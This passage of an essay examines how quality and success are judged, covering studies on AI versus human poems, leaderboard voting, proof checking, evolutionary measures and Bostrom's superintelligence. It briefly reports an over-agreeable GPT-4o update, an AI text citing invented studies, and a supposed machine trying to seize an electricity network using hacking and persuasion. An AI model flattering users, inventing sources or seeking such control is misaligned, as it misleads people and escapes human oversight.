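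Later studies have also found readers close to guessing. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers each judged six poems and attributed 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to people. With only 150 judgements of each kind, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) tested 126 Czech speakers on real stanzas and stanzas that GPT-4.5 had written to continue the same poems. The readers were right 45.8% of the time. A literary background made no difference, but only nine readers had an advanced or professional one, so the study is weak evidence about the practised judges Hume had in mind.

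### Liking it and thinking a person made it

The Czech readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were by AI, although the AI poems did as well as the human ones or better on average. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger online test. In it, 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, and the median participant got 60% right. Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged it, 76.6% said a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of everyone else's judgements of the same pictures. The link between choosing a picture as a favourite and believing a human had made it was about as strong when the picture was by AI.

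Believing that a person made a picture may lead people to like it more, or liking it may lead them to infer that a person made it. In the poetry experiment, readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale raised the chance that a reader would attribute the poem to a person by 11.5 percentage points. This fits the second explanation, but readers may have already guessed who wrote a poem before they rated it.

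Experiments with false labels are more informative, because the work stays the same and only the stated author changes. *Human or machine?* gave readers a translation by a person. When it was labeled as AI work, 90% of readers thought a machine had produced it, compared with 10% when it was labeled correctly. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less well worded when they were labeled as written by ChatGPT. The differences were small, and both kinds of question got high ratings.

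The effect of a label also depends on what people expect. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reviews experiments in which people heard the same recording attributed to different composers. Listeners liked classical pieces less when they thought AI had composed them, but an AI label didn't consistently make them like electronic music less.

Such influences may also affect judgments of logical argument. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 students in China to rate the logic of two unlabelled extracts on the same topic, one by an AI system and one by a student. About nine in ten guessed which was the AI's. Most of those with a preference favoured the student's extract, although both had serious faults. The AI's cited invented studies, and the student's drifted from the argument. Readers who preferred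 the AI's extract praised its evidence, while those who preferred the student's called it coherent.

In a second study, 233 volunteers rated the same extracts and answered questions about AI. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about AI's ability to reason influenced their ratings. The evidence for this is weak, because they measured those beliefs without changing them and used only one pair of texts. Reading a poor argument by an AI could instead have lowered someone's opinion of AI. In their table of averages, as labelled, people who preferred the AI's extract even had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic, 3.46 against 3.76 on a six-point scale. The invented studies are better evidence that the judges made mistakes, since anyone can check whether a cited study exists.

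### From votes to a leaderboard

Many comparisons of chatbots rely on votes. On LMArena, a public website, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one score, *R*. On the scale that leaderboards usually use, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

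If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A's chance of winning a vote is therefore 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. The method uses this formula to find the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

*Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* collected 1,049 votes between human and AI titles for the same articles, and the AI titles won 61.8% of them. On the leaderboard scale that is a lead of about 84 points. But a single score doesn't show that 16 of the 21 raters preferred the AI titles and five preferred the human ones. If half of a site's voters always chose A and the other half always chose B, both would get the same score, as they would if every voter tossed a coin, so the scores alone don't show whether voters were indifferent or sharply divided.

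Voters also tend to favor longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type, so LMArena has added these features to its calculation to estimate how much they matter. Suppose voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If model A's answers are always longer and win 64% of the votes, its odds are about 1.78 to 1. Dividing 1.78 by 1.5 gives odds of about 1.19 to 1, so A would win only about 54% of the votes if length made no difference. This correction can go too far, since an answer is sometimes longer because it explains more.

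Developers can take advantage of voters' habits. In April 2025, Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted for conversation, and that version reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

Flattery can raise the ratings people give. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively agreeable. The company later said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot rated its answers as better and came away more convinced that they were in the right. Their ratings showed which answers they liked, but treating those ratings as a measure of good advice assumes that people can recognise good advice about their own quarrels.

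### Correct proofs and deep ones

Mathematicians can sometimes judge one part of a proof's quality, its correctness, without relying on human referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct but couldn't check all of its computer calculations. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof in a formal language, and computers finished checking it in 2014.

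A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is an axiom or definition, or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone likes it, and people who distrust one checker can write another. They still have to read the statement of the theorem themselves, because a checker can accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one they meant to prove.

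Whether a theorem is worth proving is a different matter. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy notes that, leaving out palindromes and numbers that end in zero, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). A computer can confirm this almost instantly by trying every case, but Hardy thought it held little interest for a mathematician. He admired theorems whose ideas connect with many other ideas, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

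We can check part of a judgement about a theorem's quality by counting how many later proofs rely on it. But someone who values surprise, or a very short proof, may rank theorems differently without being mistaken. A claim about depth can also include a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and he expected that nobody would for many years. Military codes now depend on it, but his failed prediction doesn't mean he was wrong to find number theory beautiful.

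### Mistakes and differences of taste

If a disagreement between judges would disappear once they had the facts right, it involves a mistake. Someone who praised the AI's extract for its evidence has to withdraw that praise on learning that the studies don't exist, although he may still like the prose. A student who rates identical wording lower because of a label has also made a mistake.

A reader who values a poem less after learning that no person wrote it isn't necessarily making a mistake. She may value poems as messages from other people, just as von Wright's grandson valued his grandfather's knife for where it came from. Hume would object that a critic should consider only the work. That is a sensible rule for judging how well a poem is written, but she can still care about other things.

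Hume accepted that in some differences of taste, neither side is at fault. He suggested that a reader's favourite author might be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty, and he thought no standard could settle which age was right. He also excused people for enjoying characters who resemble people of their own country and time. But he considered it a real fault for a work to present vice as virtue. That judgment depends on a moral standard, so a critic who rejects the standard won't see the fault.

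A beginner's preference for ChatGPT's verse over Whitman's is harder to interpret. If she came to prefer Whitman after a year of reading, she might have begun to notice things she used to miss. But she might also have grown tired of regular rhymes, as people tire of a song, and that wouldn't show that her earlier pleasure was a mistake. We can learn more by having an experienced reader show her what he hears in Whitman, such as an allusion or a change of rhythm. Hume noted that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. If she notices everything the experienced reader does and still prefers the simpler poem, they differ in taste.

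Even when Hume's judges agree, their verdicts depend on what human minds are like. A visitor from another planet could find the key in the cask and confirm that the wine contained traces of iron and leather, yet have no reason to prefer the wine without them.

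## Are there measures of success that nobody chose?

Survival, as a measure of success, seems to depend much less on human preferences than beauty does, since natural selection was at work billions of years before anyone asked which species was superior. A visitor from another planet might have no taste in wine, but its ancestors must have survived. Some biologists prefer to measure success by improvement in adaptation, and one writer on AI judges each agent by its own goals. A direct contest may also have a winner without needing a judge.

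### Outlasting everyone else

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that people reason in a circle about their own success. They judge species by technology, culture and control of the environment, all products of general intelligence, and then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. He suggests that a cheetah that could reason might decide that speed mattered most. He proposes measuring success by how long a lineage lasts before it dies out, because this applies to every organism and because an extinct species can't achieve anything else.

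Humans do badly by this measure. The ages in this table are Klotz's, and the numbers of living species are rough modern totals.

| Group | Age | Living species |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7–3.5 billion years | Thousands |
| Nautiloids | About 500 million years | Fewer than ten |
| Horseshoe crabs | Over 450 million years | 4 |
| Sharks | Over 400 million years | Over 500 |
| Crocodilians | About 250 million years | Around 25 |
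| *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 years | 1 |

Klotz's calculation that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* compares a whole group of species with a single one. None of the four living species of horseshoe crab is close to 450 million years old. If we enter humans in the table as mammals, our age rises to over 200 million years, not far short of the crocodilians'.

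Humans and horseshoe crabs are equally old if we trace both back to their shared ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago. Neither line of descent has broken since. We call the crabs older because they have changed less. Measuring success by age therefore favors lineages that change little, and someone has to decide how much change ends one lineage and starts another.

Comparing single species would be fairer, but *Homo sapiens* is not extinct, so we don't know how long it will last. Suppose mammal species last a million years on average and are equally likely to die out in any year. About 74% of them would then reach 300,000 years, roughly the current age of our species. If general intelligence raised the average to ten million years, 97% would. Our survival so far is therefore very weak evidence about whether intelligence helps a species last. This supports Klotz's main conclusion,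 which is only that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question. He also admits that his examples suffer from survivorship bias, since we notice the surviving old lineages and not the many that died out.

Whether intelligence helps a lineage persist is a factual question, and Klotz offers some evidence. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but large-brained mammals are more at risk of extinction, partly because they breed slowly. About 76% of species disappeared when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. Small animals with varied diets did best, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid, which none of those animals could have done.

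He goes too far in suggesting that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. As he notes, cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen. This probably poisoned many of the organisms alive at the time, and some geologists think it also set off a worldwide glaciation that threatened the cyanobacteria too.

Klotz calls persistence a measure of success that is neutral about intelligence, but he grants that it is one of several. Plants come first by total mass, and insects have roughly 200 times as many species as mammals. *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy* makes the stronger claim that evolutionary success "is measured solely by persistence". Natural selection explains why some lineages have survived, but it doesn't make survival the only thing worth calling success.

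If lasting were all that mattered, the most successful things would not be alive. Some zircon crystals from Western Australia are about 4.4 billion years old, older than any known trace of life. We leave them out because we have chosen, reasonably, to compare how long living things last. We also have to choose whether to measure the organisms or their genetic code. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, quoted in Lem.pl's *Votum separatum*, a supercomputer lecturing on evolution tells people that organisms are only scaffolding for passing on the code. If we measure how long the code lasts, humans do almost as well as bacteria, because we carry versions of some of the same ancient genes.

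Some writers know which answer they want before they choose the measure. *Updating Darwin* holds that any definition of fitness must be wrong if it doesn't rank bacteria above humans, and that any definition of complexity must be wrong if it doesn't rank humans above bacteria. Both rankings may be sensible, but a measure accepted only if it produces a certain ranking can't be independent evidence for that ranking.

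### Getting better at a way of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould also ranks bacteria first in *Full House* (1996). According to Kirkus Reviews, he considers them the most numerous and successful form of life ever. *Scholar Takes a Skeptical View of Man's Evolutionary Assessment* (Schultz, 1996) quotes his warning against reading too much into humanity's "transient domination". *Where is the Progress?* (Rocha, 1998) describes his main aim as discrediting the idea of progress in biology.

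The most complex organisms are much more complex now than they were three billion years ago. Gould argued that this is because life began close to a "left wall", the lowest complexity at which anything can live. Lineages could become more complex than this minimum but not less, so some were bound to become more complex even if evolution had no tendency in that direction.

A simple model using fair coin tosses shows how this works. Each of 1,000 lineages starts at level 0, then moves up a level on heads and down a level on tails, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there on tails. After 100 tosses per lineage, the average level is about 7.5 and the highest is probably above 30, but level 0 is still the most common, with about 8% of the lineages.

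Whether we see progress depends on the statistic we use. The maximum and average complexity have both risen a long way, while the most common level hasn't changed. Gould was right that the rise doesn't prove a drive towards complexity. But ranking bacteria first because they are the most common is as much a choice as ranking humans first because they are near the maximum. *Beyond the Second Law* also objects that there are many ways to be complex, so a single scale that starts at a minimum misrepresents them, much as a single scale misrepresents intelligence.

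In *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, Hugh Desmond questions the fair-coin assumption. For body size, this is the assumption that over millions of years, environments favour larger bodies exactly as often as smaller ones. Nobody knows whether that is true, and Desmond argues that the assumption is as speculative as the older belief that evolution consistently favours size or intelligence.

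In *Human Chauvinism* (1997), a review of Gould's book, Richard Dawkins defined progress differently, as the accumulation of features that make a lineage better at its own way of life. A lineage can progress in this sense without anyone regarding it as more like us. Hawks progress when they evolve to see mice from further away, and mice progress when they evolve to be harder to see.

Dawkins's definition removes most of the human content from the standard, but it also removes the overall ranking. Under it, a hawk can rank above its ancestor, but hawks can't rank above mice, or humans above bacteria, because they have different ways of life. Even within a lineage, the ranking may not last. Desmond reports Gould's example of the woolly mammoth, which was better suited to the cold than a modern elephant but not generally superior. If the climate warms, its thick coat becomes a handicap.

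Philosophers disagree about whether "better" is a neutral word when applied to evolution. *Values in evolutionary biology* gives the usual definition of progress as a "change towards the better", which is partly descriptive and partly evaluative. Elliott Sober similarly defined progress as directional change plus values. Desmond answers that better adaptation can mean better by the "preferences" of natural selection, with no reference to human ones. Natural selection doesn't literally prefer anything, but his point doesn't depend on the metaphor. We can call a hawk's eyesight better for hunting without approving of hunting, just as Geach could call someone a good burglar.

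The neutral sense doesn't cover everything people want to know about progress. In "On the Darwinian View of Progress", published in the *London Review of Books*, the economist Amartya Sen contrasts judging progress by what a species is like with judging it by the quality of the lives its members can lead. The two judgments can be very different. There are more than 20 billion chickens, and breeders have adapted many of them very closely to farm life, but few people would want to live that way. Sen's standard openly includes values, which is the reason for using it.

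### Judging an agent by its own goals

An evaluator who doesn't want to impose any values could ask how well each agent gets what *it* wants. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this idea into a number. His measure needs the agent's ranking of possible outcomes, from best to worst, and a way of counting the outcomes. We count how many are at least as good for the agent as the one it achieved, then calculate

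bits = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

An agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes gets log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. One that achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities gets 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The agent with the most bits is therefore the one whose result, by its own ranking, would have been least likely to occur by chance.

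Comparing an agent with chance removes the human baseline. Yudkowsky points out that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find them very hard. His measure starts from random selection, so it also counts the parts of a solution that people work out without noticing.

The difficulty is in counting the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot wants coffee and gets it. If the possible outcomes are coffee, tea and no drink, it has hit one in three, which is worth about 1.6 bits. If we distinguish thirty kinds of tea, it has hit one in 32, which is worth 5 bits, though it has done nothing differently. The fraction would stay the same if we divided every outcome into the same number of smaller ones, but the robot's preferences give us no reason to divide them that way. Universal intelligence has a similar problem because it weights environments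 by simplicity.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of an outcome at least as good if the agent did nothing or took some default action. If someone brings round coffee on half of all days anyway, getting it counts as 1 bit of optimisation. In a desert, where the chance might be one in a million, it counts as about 20 bits. This seems an improvement, since coffee is harder to get in a desert. But one commenter on the proposal argues that finding the correct default is essentially the whole problem, because we would already need to know what makes some tasks harder than others.

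In simple cases, we can measure how often an outcome happens by default. Suppose a flock of sheep ends up in its pen on one evening in 64 without a dog, and on every evening with one. If the dog wants them all in the pen, it contributes 6 bits, and anyone who counts the evenings will get the same answer. We still have to decide whether "without a dog" means no dog at all or a dog running about at random, because the sheep might behave very differently in the two cases.

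We also have to know what the agent wants. Thirty coin tosses can come out in about a billion ways, so if someone wanted exactly the sequence that came up, the result scores 30 bits. We could say this about any sequence by inventing a preference for it afterwards. Yudkowsky replies that attributing a preference to something has to help us describe or predict what happens. A preference for one particular sequence of thirty tosses takes as long to describe as the sequence itself, so it explains nothing. "The dog wants the sheep in the pen" is short and predicts what the dog will do tomorrow evening as well as this evening.

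A more basic objection is that an agent's score can depend on how demanding its goals are. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home. Very few possible states of the world would be as good for that person, so simply counting them gives an enormous score. Using a default probability fixes this, because the person was probably going to watch television anyway. But the score still doesn't measure whether watching television was worth wanting.

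The number of bits also doesn't distinguish intelligence from advantages such as wealth and power, which, as an early comment on Yudkowsky's proposal points out, help people achieve unlikely goals too. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as the number of bits alone. An heir who buys a good result uses more resources than someone who works it out, so efficiency distinguishes the two. But measuring efficiency requires deciding how to compare money with time and energy, and "cross-domain" requires deciding which domains to include. Using the agent's own goals as the standard removes the evaluator's preferences about outcomes, but not the evaluator's decisions about resources, domains and what would have happened otherwise.

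### When one side simply wins

In 1977 a hospital cook in Somalia caught the last natural case of smallpox. Vaccination had left the virus with nobody to infect. Klotz lists the eradication of smallpox among the achievements of general intelligence, but we don't have to admire intelligence to see that humans defeated the virus. The virus had no standards for judging the result, and no such standard could have made it spread again.

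The winner of a contest of this kind is whichever side survives or gets its way in the end. Biologists have also defined progress this way. Desmond cites Geerat Vermeij's concept of *competitive progress*, on which later organisms are better if they can outcompete earlier ones. In an extreme example, Yudkowsky (2007) says in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that life's first self-copying molecule would be eaten instantly in today's ecology.

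He is probably right, but the result depends on where they meet. If we sent a butterfly back to the early Earth, it would die within minutes because there was almost no oxygen, and the primitive molecule would win. A modern bacterium that lives without oxygen might win in both places, which would be much better evidence that it was the stronger competitor.

Biologists have run a real contest across time, though over a much shorter period. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived water fleas and their parasites from different layers of mud at the bottom of a pond. On average, parasites were best at infecting hosts from about their own time. If later parasites were simply better, they would have been best at infecting hosts from every period. Later parasites did more harm to the hosts they infected, but the ability to infect seems to have cycled rather than steadily improved.

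Even at a single time, competitors can also form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as can happen among chess players. In experiments by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2002), one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* made a poison that killed a second strain. The second strain grew faster than a third, which was resistant to the poison, and the resistant strain grew faster than the poisonous one. Only the resistant strain survived when the researchers mixed all three in a flask, but all three survived when they grew in patches on a plate. Nobody's opinion affected either result, but we can't say which strain is the best competitor without saying where they compete.

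Winning also doesn't show why a side won. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales. They compete with the reds for food, but they also carry a virus that rarely harms them and often kills reds. Two people who agree that the greys have replaced the reds may still disagree about whether the greys are superior. One may see the virus as bad luck for the reds, while the other may count the greys' resistance to it as an advantage like any other.

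Contests therefore come closer than the other measures to working without an evaluator, but only for showing which side won. We need an evaluator again if we treat winning as proof of general merit. A burglar who overpowers a chess master has won a contest, but he has shown only that he can overpower that person, not that he is better at chess or anything else.

Unlike someone with no interest in chess, who can ignore an endgame, the losers of a contest can't always ignore it. A red squirrel can't decline to compete for food, and if it loses, it goes without something it needs, whether or not it accepts food-gathering as a test of squirrels. Even if a criterion gives reasons only to those with a relevant interest, almost every living thing has such an interest in a contest over food, land or survival.

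### Domains of interest to whom?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, in *Superintelligence* (2014), leaves it to an evaluator to decide which "domains of interest" a machine must lead in. The definition also uses human performance as its standard of comparison.

Suppose a machine is far better than any person at planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and scientific research, but writes dull poetry and can't judge a joke. A literary critic might say it fails Bostrom's test, while a general might say it passes. If the machine tried to take control of an electricity network, its success would depend on its abilities, its access and how well people defended the network, not on either person's judgment.

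The abilities Bostrom thinks would matter most in such a struggle include strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence. Unlike a list of domains that people find interesting, this one could be wrong about which abilities help. If every important computer was secure, for example, hacking would give no advantage and wouldn't belong on the list, however much it interested people.

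Comparing machines with humans is also better justified here than in most tests. If the question is whether a machine could prevail over people, human abilities matter because people are the competitors, whether or not they are the natural measure of intelligence. A red squirrel's abilities matter in the same way to whether grey squirrels will replace it. The human baseline would then have to include what people can do together, with their tools and institutions, rather than what one person can do alone in a test.

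Because intelligence is a thick concept, a critic who thinks the machine's goals are worthless might also refuse to call it intelligent. The machine could still take the steel and electricity that the critic wanted for something else. Whether that would be *bad* depends on the values of everyone affected, not only those of the person who wrote the definition. A machine could also meet Bostrom's definition and have little effect, if it had no way of acting on the world or no goal that conflicted with anyone else's.

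### Changing the world or changing oneself

This way of thinking about contests still gives much weight to control of the environment, which Klotz includes among the standards that flatter humans. Lem suggests an alternative in a passage of *Summa Technologiae* reproduced on Lem.pl. He imagines a world whose disturbances are too great for any society to control. Intelligent beings there might develop biological technology before physical technology, and would alter their own bodies to suit the world rather than reshaping it as humans do.

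Lem anticipates the objection that this wouldn't be intelligence, since every species adapts to its surroundings as it evolves. But a species adapts because some of its members die or fail to reproduce, and none of them has to foresee the result. Lem's beings could predict a colder century, compare several changes to their bodies and choose one. If planning a heated city is intelligent, planning a body that doesn't need heating seems intelligent too. Altering the environment therefore isn't necessary for intelligence, and it isn't enough to show it either, since cyanobacteria changed the whole atmosphere without planning anything.

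Lem's beings would score very differently on Yudkowsky's measure depending on which possible outcomes it included. If it included only states of their surroundings, they would seem to have achieved almost nothing. If it also included states of their own bodies, they might score as highly as the builders of a city, because a body that can survive in such a world is at least as unlikely to arise by chance as a city. Leaving out their bodies would be the same mistake as testing an elephant's insight with a stick.

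Control of the environment therefore looks like a human criterion when people treat it as success in itself, but less clearly so when they treat it as a means of winning, because a rival may be part of the environment. If city-builders came to mine the planet where Lem's beings live, they might change conditions faster than the beings could change themselves. But a disturbance that flattened the cities could leave the beings unharmed.

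Medicine has examples of both results. Vaccination changed the smallpox virus's surroundings by making people immune, and the virus never adapted. Penicillin changed the surroundings of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infected wounds, in the 1940s, and within about a decade resistant strains were common in hospitals. The bacteria adapted only through changes in their own bodies, without a plan or any control over the drug.
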